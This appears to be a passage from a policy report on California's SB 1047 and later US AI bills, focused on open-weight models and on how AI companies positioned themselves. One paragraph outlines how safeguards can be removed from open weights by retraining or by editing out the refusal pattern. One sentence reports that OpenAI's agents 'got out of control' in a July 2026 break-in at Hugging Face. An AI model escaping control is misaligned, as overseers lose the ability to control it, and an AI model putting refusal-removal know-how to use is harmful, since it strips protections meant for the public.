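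Four days after the firm's letter, Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in a Fortune op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. She predicted that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". That was an exaggeration even on the strictest reading, since the bill would not have applied to any model below the thresholds. Two other AI researchers replied publicly, Bengio (2024) in Fortune with *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, and Marcus in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Marcus pointed out that the latest version of the bill seemed to exempt open models once they had left the original developer's control.

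The op-ed spread more widely than the replies. CalChamber (2024) promoted it to California businesses on August 9. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* reports that the eight House Democrats who wrote to Newsom on August 15 cited it prominently, as did Nancy Pelosi, who called Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally". OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter opposing the bill. Neither the op-ed nor the congressional statements mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's stake in Li's startup. The stake doesn't make Li's argument wrong, but it was relevant to readers who took Li for a disinterested academic.

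The House members also wrongly wrote that the bill would force companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that did not yet exist. The June 5 text had required developers to implement such guidance, but after June 20 they only had to consider it. Gandhi corrected the members on this and added that NIST had released guidance in July. The second correction was only partly right, because Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, had already conceded to Lofgren that NIST's guidance was not final, though the agency had published a detailed draft.

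After the August amendments removed the ambiguity, the shutdown claim was false. Open releases still carried legal risk because of the duty of reasonable care. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model openly.

### Did the bill cover small startups?

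Li warned that the bill would punish "budding coders and entrepreneurs" for failing to predict every use of their models. This was false as a description of whom the bill regulated, because it exempted new models that cost less than $100 million to train.

Andreessen Horowitz did, however, find a gap in the bill's fine-tuning rule. Under the early August text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations was responsible for the result, and the rule set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning. Brookings attributes the firm's claim that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" to a misreading of the word "developer", but on this point the firm had read the text of the time correctly.

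The gap would not have caught a small company in 2024. An Nvidia H100 performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 21 million hours to do that much fine-tuning:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^10 seconds

At $2 an hour, the chips would cost about $42 million. But computing gets cheaper, and from 2027 a state office could have changed the fine-tuning threshold. The firm exaggerated when it said this power had no guardrails, because the office would have had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards. Still, a cost floor was the obvious remedy, and the final text included one of $10 million. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener presented the floor as a response to the open-source community.

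Other parts of the firm's argument were wrong. It claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the definition of a developer required large-scale training or fine-tuning. It also counted three existing models, including GPT-4, as over the fine-tuning threshold, using figures for their entire training. The threshold applied only to further training of a covered model, and no covered model was known to exist.

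The firm also pointed out that several startups in its portfolio had each raised well over $100 million to train models. A few well-funded startups might have had to comply. Lovely (2024) asked in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* why a company that could afford to train such a model couldn't afford basic safety practices.

### What the critics got right

Under the May 16 version of the bill, one company could retrain another's model indefinitely, and the original developer would remain responsible for it. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this its most serious problem. He proposed shifting responsibility once the new training exceeded 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The June 5 text adopted a 25 percent rule, which the committee replaced with a fixed compute threshold two weeks later.

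Neither version fully solved the problem. The committee doubted that a developer could answer for a model after someone else had given it nearly a third more training. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text. By comparison, OpenAI advised that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that amount. A customer could therefore change a model's behavior long before becoming legally responsible for it. The final standard of reasonable care would have reduced this problem, since a court would have asked what precautions the original developer could reasonably take.

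Mowshowitz also objected to how the spring drafts measured a model's contribution to a disaster. The drafts compared a person using a covered model with someone who had no access to any covered model. As covered models spread, almost any difficult task would have counted as easier with one. The committee replaced the comparison with an exemption for publicly available information, which it admitted was also imperfect.

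Some drafting errors would have helped the companies. Under the June 5 text, a developer might have escaped most of its duties by copying its own model to other hardware and treating the copy as an exempt derivative. The committee closed that loophole.

### Where supporters overstated their case

Wiener's July letter also contained errors. He assured the two investment firms that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill at the time also allowed suits over an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings made a smaller mistake about the final version. It said the attorney general could sue only once harm was imminent or had occurred, but the bill still allowed injunctions earlier.

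Wiener also called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced. Victims could sue under existing law, but SB 1047 would have added new fines and court orders, so Andreessen Horowitz was right that large developers would face new liability.

The two sides also disagreed about companies outside California. Y Combinator claimed that the bill would not burden them, and Wiener replied that it covered any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text required no connection with California, and the June definition of a developer did not include such a requirement. Wiener's description was closer to how California could have enforced the law in practice, but he had presented it as what the text required.

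Mowshowitz went too far when he denied that the bill would create a new regulator. The Frontier Model Division could not arrest anyone or block a release, but the May version of the bill required developers to implement its guidance.

### Did the corrections reduce the opposition?

Opponents' complaints helped change the bill's text, but false claims were only part of the reason. According to Brookings, the claim about proof "likely played a role" in the switch to reasonable care. But Wiener was also negotiating with Anthropic and trying to win votes, and the sources don't show how much each of these mattered. The change to the perjury clause was the clearest response to a misleading attack. The new wording on shutdown and fine-tuning fixed real defects.

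Apart from Anthropic's partial shift, the changes won over few of the bill's prominent critics. The California Chamber of Commerce had acknowledged "important steps" for open source in June but still opposed the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) accepted that the August amendments were made in good faith, but still argued that developers could not "certify certain outcomes", even though the bill now required only reasonable care.

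Outdated readings of the bill persisted elsewhere. While it awaited Newsom's decision, the law professor Mark Lemley explained the opposition in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He still listed the difficulty of keeping an effective "off switch" for open models among the objections, though he added that amendments had reduced the harm to open source.

### What did voters think?

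Both camps also cited polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, reported in its *New Poll* (July 2024) that 59 percent of California voters supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Its *Poll* (August 2024) put support at 65 percent and opposition at 25 percent. A survey for one of the bill's sponsors had found 77 percent support in the state, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

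The July question gave arguments from both sides but presented them unequally. As AIPI (2024) worded it, supporters warned of cyberattacks, while opponents accused them of "fear mongering" and complained about red tape. A respondent could easily have thought the opponents were dismissive.

Another poll produced the opposite result. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that only 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, interviewed them online from August 9 to 12. The question included claims that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, but no argument for the bill. Just before the question, respondents read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment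 and up to 11 million jobs.

The description of the fines was badly misleading. The maximum fine was 30 percent of a model's computing cost, and it applied only to a repeat violation, so a company would have had to spend about $67 million on one model to risk a $20 million fine. Rosenblatt did not name the survey's client. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, an article reposted on a forum by sl8 (2024), attributed the survey to the technology industry. "Push poll" usually means a campaign call disguised as a survey, but this was a real survey with a slanted question.

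In September, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of AI regulation. Ball had claimed in the spring that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", so the poll was an attempt to agree on wording with an opponent. Their main question described the safety protocols, audits, state board and lawsuits. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

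According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported it.

This is the best evidence of public support, because someone from each side had approved the question. Support was 34 points lower in Bold Decision's survey a month earlier, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Most of the difference probably came from the wording, since few voters would have known the bill's details and many were reacting to the paragraph they were shown. A small shift in public opinion between the surveys might explain some of the rest, as might Bold Decision's neutral option, which 26 percent chose.

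Even the joint poll suggests that some of the support was weak. When respondents heard more arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the question also named prominent people on each side, the split was 48 to 33. The supporters' lead went from 37 points to 26 and then to 15, although differences in the questions mean the figures aren't strictly comparable. A statewide campaign would have exposed voters to far more of these arguments.

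## Why do many open-source developers object, and what have they won?

For their joint poll, AIPI's director and Dean Ball summarized the opposition to SB 1047 with the argument that the bill would harm open-source AI. False statements about the shutdown clause had exaggerated that harm, but the argument starts from a real technical problem. Most safety rules assume that developers keep some control over a model after releasing it, which isn't true for open-weight models.

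### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that keeps its weights secret runs the model on computers it owns or rents. It can record requests, refuse some of them, close a customer's account, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model. When weights are published, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer seeing how they use it, and a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. A license can forbid misuse, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offender and go to court.

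Safeguards are also easy to remove. A model picks up most of its knowledge in the main training run, and the developer then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. That later stage changes the model's answers much more than the information stored in it. Someone with the weights can reverse it by retraining the model on a modest number of examples in which it complies. They can also remove refusals without retraining. To do this, they compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, find the pattern that produces refusals, and edit the weights to remove it. The separate filters that companies run alongside closed models aren't part of the weights, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them.

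Hardware limits who can run some open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some need specialized machines, while others fit on a personal device. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 chips. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $26 an hour, which is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a criminal gang.

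### How safety rules apply to models nobody can recall

Of the duties in AI safety bills, shutdown requirements are the hardest to apply to open-weight models. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and other organizations that favor open AI, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once someone else has downloaded it, and that the bill didn't explain how a shutdown switch could work after that. Lawmakers can apply the duty to every copy, which amounts to a ban on open releases, or only to copies the developer controls, which leaves out the copies that most worry safety advocates.

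SB 1047 ended up with the narrower duty, but Congress now faces the same choice. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Its effect on open weights depends on whether the duty covers copies on other people's machines.

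The arguments about liability for modified versions are more evenly balanced. If developers are liable for everything others build from their weights, their safest course is to publish nothing. But if their liability ends at the first modification, they can release a model knowing that someone will soon remove its safeguards. SB 1047 based the limit on the amount of retraining, which would have left the original developer responsible for easily foreseeable tampering that takes little retraining. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which reopens the question.

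Approval before release also works differently for open weights. A regulator can withdraw its approval of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it gets only one chance with a model that anyone can copy, so it has reason to be stricter. It also has to consider what people could turn the model into. The spring drafts of SB 1047 therefore counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to demonstrate it. The AI Alliance objected that retraining could "introduce almost anything". That's an exaggeration, since teaching a model something really new takes data and computation, but testers do need a limit on how much retraining to assume.

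Incident reporting is the easiest duty to combine with openness, because a developer can report only what it finds out. But a developer finds out much less about a model running on other people's computers, so the government learns least about the models that are hardest to monitor. Rules about stolen weights have no purpose once the developer has published the weights.

### The case for openness, and the replies

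Much of the community's case is about competition. Like the startups that opposed SB 1047, the AI Alliance feared that large companies would stop giving models away. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds that customers who can run a model themselves don't depend on a single supplier. Hugging Face and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, both signed it.

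Andrew Ng was more worried about who would write the rules. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he argued that the small board planned for the Frontier Model Division would be easy to lobby, and that companies hostile to open source could press it to lower the fine-tuning threshold or raise the cost of compliance. Many open-source contributors earn nothing from their work and couldn't pay for lawyers, auditors or lobbyists. He also feared that a jury might decide years later that safeguards that seemed sensible at the time were not "reasonable".

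The $100 million floor addresses most of the worry about volunteers, and Wiener later removed the division. The worry about dependence on large companies is harder to dismiss, because exempting a startup from a law doesn't help it if the law deters Meta from releasing the model the startup builds on. But open release also carries a risk, since when several companies publish powerful weights, the safety of all of them depends on the least careful one.

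Researchers particularly want access to weights because they can usually see only a closed model's answers. With the weights, they can study what happens inside a model, change it and repeat each other's experiments. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Fei-Fei Li said that universities are among the biggest providers of open-source software, and that the bill might end up protecting the large technology companies. Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act*, its comments on a draft European code, that the draft discouraged developers from sharing their safety evaluations.

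Research doesn't always require public release, however. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for "selective openness", a range of options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. A developer might, for instance, give the weights to universities that agree to protect them. This would serve most academic research, but the developer would decide who can study its product, and it wouldn't help startups.

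The security argument comes from ordinary software. The July letter argues that open-source code became trustworthy because many people could look for its faults, and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The AI Alliance made the same case in 2024, citing a joint statement on safety and openness that Mozilla had organized in 2023, with more than 1,200 signatures. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of the argument, since OpenAI's agents ran on closed models and still got out of control.

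The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. Programmers can read source code and usually agree on what counts as a bug, but they can learn very little from a model's billions of numbers alone. More importantly, a company with vulnerable software wants it repaired, while someone using a model to plan an attack prefers the version without the safeguard and can keep it forever. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop running its agents.

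The signatories have a stronger point about defense. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the people who maintain software need comparable tools to find vulnerabilities first. Open weights are one way to supply those tools, and the federal draft of June 2026 proposed another. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have required AI companies to give open-source developers access to advanced models for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Those developers had been struggling with the volume of AI-generated bug reports.

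The open-source community's most important technical demand is that regulators count only the "marginal" risk a model adds beyond existing tools, including existing models. If a chatbot gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, releasing it adds little danger. Hugging Face has similarly asked that rules be based on risks for which there is an established scientific consensus.

This is the right way to judge a single release, but it can mislead for a long series of them. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the last one. Every developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference, yet after ten releases the chance has risen by five points. Leaving other models out of the baseline avoids this problem, but it means blaming a developer for help that people could already get elsewhere. Much of the disagreement over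 open weights is about this choice of baseline, which legislators have mostly made in a few words of a definition.

### Whom does the AI Alliance represent?

Meta and IBM led the Alliance when it started in December 2023. Its other early members included NASA, Oracle, Intel, the physics laboratory CERN and the Linux Foundation, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models*. The letter against SB 1047 mostly cited work by companies, such as IBM, Meta, Databricks, Snowflake and ServiceNow, and also mentioned member universities.

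Few of these members would have had to comply. The letter acknowledged that no openly available model had reached 10^26 operations, and of the companies it named, Meta was the most likely to train one. The others took part mainly as users of open models. Their interests overlap with Meta's because everyone in the coalition wants the next open model to be released.

Companies that release model weights want their responsibility for a model to end as soon as someone else retrains it, while small companies that do the retraining would rather leave it with the original developer. The amendments to SB 1047 favored first one side, then the other. In June 2024 Wiener promised that developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, Bloomberg Law reported. This helped Meta but moved the burden onto whoever did the fine-tuning. The $10 million floor, added in August,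 protected smaller fine-tuners.

Academics have their own interests, but they are not fully independent of the companies. Li's institute at Stanford receives money from technology companies, including Google and IBM. Volunteer projects differ from both. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that grew out of an online volunteer community, publishes training data and code as well as weights, so its work can be "open source" in a fuller sense than Meta's models.

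In a 2023 paper on the European AI Act, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the software platform GitHub and other organizations asked for a tiered approach, with baseline obligations and further duties above them, Tech Brew (2023) reported. They objected mainly to a clause requiring developers to show "full control of the development chain", which they said created "insurmountable barriers" for open projects. Their demand was more limited than that of the AI Alliance, whose first preference was for California to stop regulating model development and regulate high-risk uses instead.

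The AI Alliance therefore represents a real coalition, but not the whole open-source community. Its arguments about downloaded copies were correct regardless of who funded them. Its claim that SB 1047 seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level" is much less convincing, because the bill's drafters repeatedly amended it to accommodate open releases.

Volunteers also find it hard to take part in negotiations over bills. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded California legislators to fix several recent bills that assumed one company would control a product from start to finish. But Slater warns of a "capacity gap", because this work takes people who understand both the technology and the law. Large companies employ such people, which helps explain why legislators hear the companies' version of the community's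 interests first.

### What the states conceded

The Alliance had asked Wiener to make the exemption from the bill's main duties workable, limit developers' obligations to cases where they have control, and add explicit exceptions for open source throughout the text. Legislators deleted the exemption instead of repairing it. They accepted the limit for shutdowns but not for the general duty of reasonable care, and they didn't add the broad exceptions. The final bill did reserve one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community.

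Open developers won more in California's SB 53, largely because it drops SB 1047's shutdown duty and release ban, the two parts that fit open weights worst. Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53 as a transparency law. Publishing weights still counts as deploying a model, so an open developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report like anyone else.

The incident rules in California and New York are also fairly lenient toward open releases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both states count some events as incidents only if they cause actual harm, a condition the June federal draft would not have imposed for those events. For example, a developer in California doesn't have to report that someone has altered its weights without permission unless the change leads to death or injury.

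| Text | Wording | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | A full shutdown covers "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives the developer controls | Downloaded copies are exempt |
| SB 1047, final version | Fine-tuning "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars" | Smaller fine-tuning projects don't take on the duties of a developer |
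| SB 53 | Security for "unreleased model weights" | No duty to guard weights already published |
| SB 53 | Excludes information available from "a source other than a foundation model" | Libraries and websites count toward the baseline, but other AI models don't |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Some reportable incidents require actual harm | Harmless changes to downloaded copies need no report |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Security for "nonpublic model weights" | No duty to guard weights already published |
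| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Releasing a model weight" can be a "substantial modification" | Opening up a closed model can require a new risk assessment |

### Open weights in the federal bills

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53's language but changes the baseline. SB 53's test is whether a model could give "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal text adds cyber weapons and uses the standard of "assistance that is not publicly available". If a model that anyone can download already gives the same help, an American developer could argue that the help is publicly available and that its own release adds no catastrophic risk. A separate clause weakens that argument by disregarding information that is public only through another AI model. A court or regulator would have to reconcile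 the two provisions.

The bill's financial thresholds would also exempt some open developers from its main duties. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that spends billions but gives its models away could stay below the revenue threshold, though the drafters may not have intended this. The bill also partly addresses Ng's fear of shifting thresholds, since the Commerce Department could only raise them, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

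The bill's incident rules are less favorable to open-source developers. Any unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if it hurt no one. A permissive license authorizes modification, so most changes to an open model would not count. But if a license forbids users to remove the safeguards, as a careful developer might want, every copy with the safeguards removed could count as an incident. The bill also lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident without limiting it to harmful cases, and a developer that publishes weights gives up control in the ordinary sense.

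Trahan has since revised the bill. In all three current proposals, the power to block a release matters most to open developers. Blocking a release is the government's last effective opportunity to intervene. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office says the SAFE AI Act would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. After a model is published, an order under that authority could reach cloud companies and download sites, but not private copies. The MONITOR Act would avoid that problem by requiring approval in advance, but every covered open release would then depend on the government's consent.

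Open-source organizations' public positions on the three bills are hard to find. The Nvidia letter is dated July 24, two days after the FRONTIER text, but it names no bill and only asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The other two proposals are very new. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft on December 2, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer said in November that the SAFE sponsors were still seeking comments, so open developers may yet ask for limits like those they won in California.

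Open-source developers have more to lose under a licensing law than under the current voluntary system. In August 2026, Hess reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration had exempted American open-weight models from its review of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as turning the administration's approach into law, so one of the most important details for companies that publish weights is whether the exemption would survive.

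### Chinese models and Western alternatives

In 2024, the argument about China was mostly a prediction that regulation would help China catch up. Hedlin reports that by the fall of 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for developers who want to run and modify a model themselves. It proposes legal protection, or a "safe harbor", for American companies that release weights.

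An American law can deter Meta or Amazon from publishing a model, but it can't remove a Chinese one from the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Opponents of restrictions can say that a ban on American releases would give up the market for a few months' delay. People worried about safety can answer that defenders use those months to repair their systems, and that an American release closer to the frontier would give them less time. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that nobody can control the weights once they are public, but that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints.

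Chinese models also explain the timing of Nvidia's letter. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, they had prompted the Trump administration to consider limits on open-weight models. The letter's 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation, but no university, and the total later passed 250. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accused it of wanting to forbid everything that makes open models useful.

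Some conservatives think the big AI companies are using federal regulation to limit their open-source competitors, as *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026) argued on the right-wing site Townhall. Closed developers would gain if free rivals disappeared, but that doesn't show that they wrote the safety bills for this purpose. Two of the three largest eventually signed a letter defending open weights.

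Congress has so far been more willing to promote American open models than to restrict them. On September 1, a House subcommittee approved Colorado Republican Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to using American open models and work with companies to remove them, according to Evans's office. The department would also publicize the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

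Companies have adopted the same theme. Amazon pitched Ergo, the open-weight model it released on December 1, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The French company Mistral, which also competes with open-weight models, signed the letter on "American AI Leadership".

Ergo came out eleven months after SB 53 took effect, so the law has not stopped large American companies from publishing weights. This is only weak evidence about stricter rules, because SB 53 allows any release with the right paperwork and requires none for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

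## Why do AI companies take different sides?

Releasing models openly explains much of Meta's position on safety bills, but very little of the split between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both keep their best models closed. In 2024, OpenAI fought SB 1047 to the end, while Anthropic came to think that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both companies have since shifted their positions, and OpenAI has changed direction more than once.

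### OpenAI: from licenses to opposition and back

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that an agency should license AI development above a certain capability level and be able to revoke licenses. SB 1047 would have gone less far, since it did not require licenses. Altman also asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source projects.

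OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 came 15 months after Altman's testimony. It didn't flatly contradict him, because he had asked for a federal regulator and the company objected to California acting alone. But in March 2025, when the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI had a good opportunity to ask for a licensing agency again. It instead proposed a voluntary partnership between government and industry, with relief from state laws for companies that took part.

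By June 2026, OpenAI had changed its position again and begun supporting tougher state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

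The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, so it can't explain the June shift. A change in the White House's position is a more plausible explanation. In November 2025, according to Politico, the Trump administration and the top AI companies largely agreed that the industry should face as few rules as possible, but the administration later took more interest in regulating frontier models. Another explanation comes from Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with ties to Anthropic. He claims that pressure from Public First made OpenAI distance itself from a rival network, Leading the Future, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI declined to comment on Leading the Future, which had received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

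### Anthropic's move toward binding rules

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that new and more powerful models should be tested and audited. But when California considered SB 1047, his company, Anthropic, asked for lighter rules. In a July 2024 letter, partly reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic urged Wiener to focus on holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" while best practices were still developing.

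Amodei gave his own account of that episode in a post on December 7, 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), reports that he expected a veto unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral. He therefore drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself, wrote most of the letter to the legislature, and called Newsom to repeat the company's position. By this account, Anthropic weakened the bill to prevent a veto. That fits the company's lukewarm endorsement in August 2024, but it is also the most flattering explanation for amendments that reduced Anthropic's own legal exposure.

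In 2025 Anthropic campaigned for transparency laws and against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The libertarian magazine Reason collected replies to the argument made by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, favored a national transparency rule but thought 50 state versions would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, said Amodei was describing state laws milder than those legislators were proposing, since many bills included audits and some had criminal penalties. Illinois now requires audits, which supports Chilson's point about them.

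Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but took longer to support New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the act had unclear definitions, but a year later Amodei listed it among the laws the company had helped to pass. The text had changed in between, so both statements could be sincere.

In the same June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that frontier models should go through mandatory technical testing, as airplanes do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His proposal went beyond President Trump's executive order on AI. Anthropic also told Congress not to override state laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges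 US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned this argument into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a waiting period to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build their successors. Under these principles, a company might also have to delay or withhold a model if the risk were too high. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although Altman had already endorsed the general idea.

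### Where the others stood

Microsoft changed its position in much the same way OpenAI first did. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed licenses for the most capable models. In a joint statement in November 2024, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz asked lawmakers to focus on misuse and to regulate only where the benefits outweighed the costs. Google never wanted a single AI regulator, and told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that existing agencies should each handle AI in their own field.

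Musk's company, xAI, is the hardest to classify. Musk backed SB 1047, but on April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado two weeks later and that the court stopped enforcement within days. The Colorado law deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so someone who fears catastrophe could consistently oppose it.

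| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May: Altman proposes licenses | August 21: letter opposing SB 1047 | March 2025: seeks relief from state laws. By June 2026: backs mandatory federal reviews |
| Anthropic | July: Amodei asks for tests and audits | August 21: SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | September 2025: endorses SB 53. November 2026: principles for binding rules |
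| Meta | July: signs the White House's voluntary commitments | Opposes SB 1047 | July 24, 2026: signs Nvidia's letter on open weights |
| Google | June: prefers existing regulators to a new AI agency | Opposes SB 1047 | July 2026: signs Nvidia's letter a few days late |
| Microsoft | May: Smith proposes licenses | November 1: joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz | July 24, 2026: signs Nvidia's letter |
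| xAI | March: Musk signs a call for a six-month pause | August: Musk says California should "probably" pass SB 1047 | April 9, 2026: sues Colorado |
| Andreessen Horowitz | June: co-founder Marc Andreessen warns of a cartel | August 2: letter attacking SB 1047 | July 24, 2026: signs Nvidia's letter |
| Y Combinator | – | June: letter against SB 1047 with startup founders | – |

### Which interests explain the differences?

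The investors' positions are the easiest to explain, because Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in many startups of the kind that feared losing access to free models under SB 1047. Meta earns its money from advertising and has used free models to attract developers. But selling a closed model doesn't make a company favor regulation, as OpenAI and Google showed in 2024.

Compliance also costs some companies less than others. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. A law requiring safety tests can appeal to a developer that already pays for them, because competitors can no longer save money by skipping them.

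Relations with the White House have divided the companies since 2025. The Justice Department helped xAI in court while Anthropic sued the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* describes Anthropic's first, preliminary win in the lawsuit in March 2026. Anthropic therefore has little goodwill to lose by annoying the administration, but more reason than most companies to fear an agency with wide discretion.

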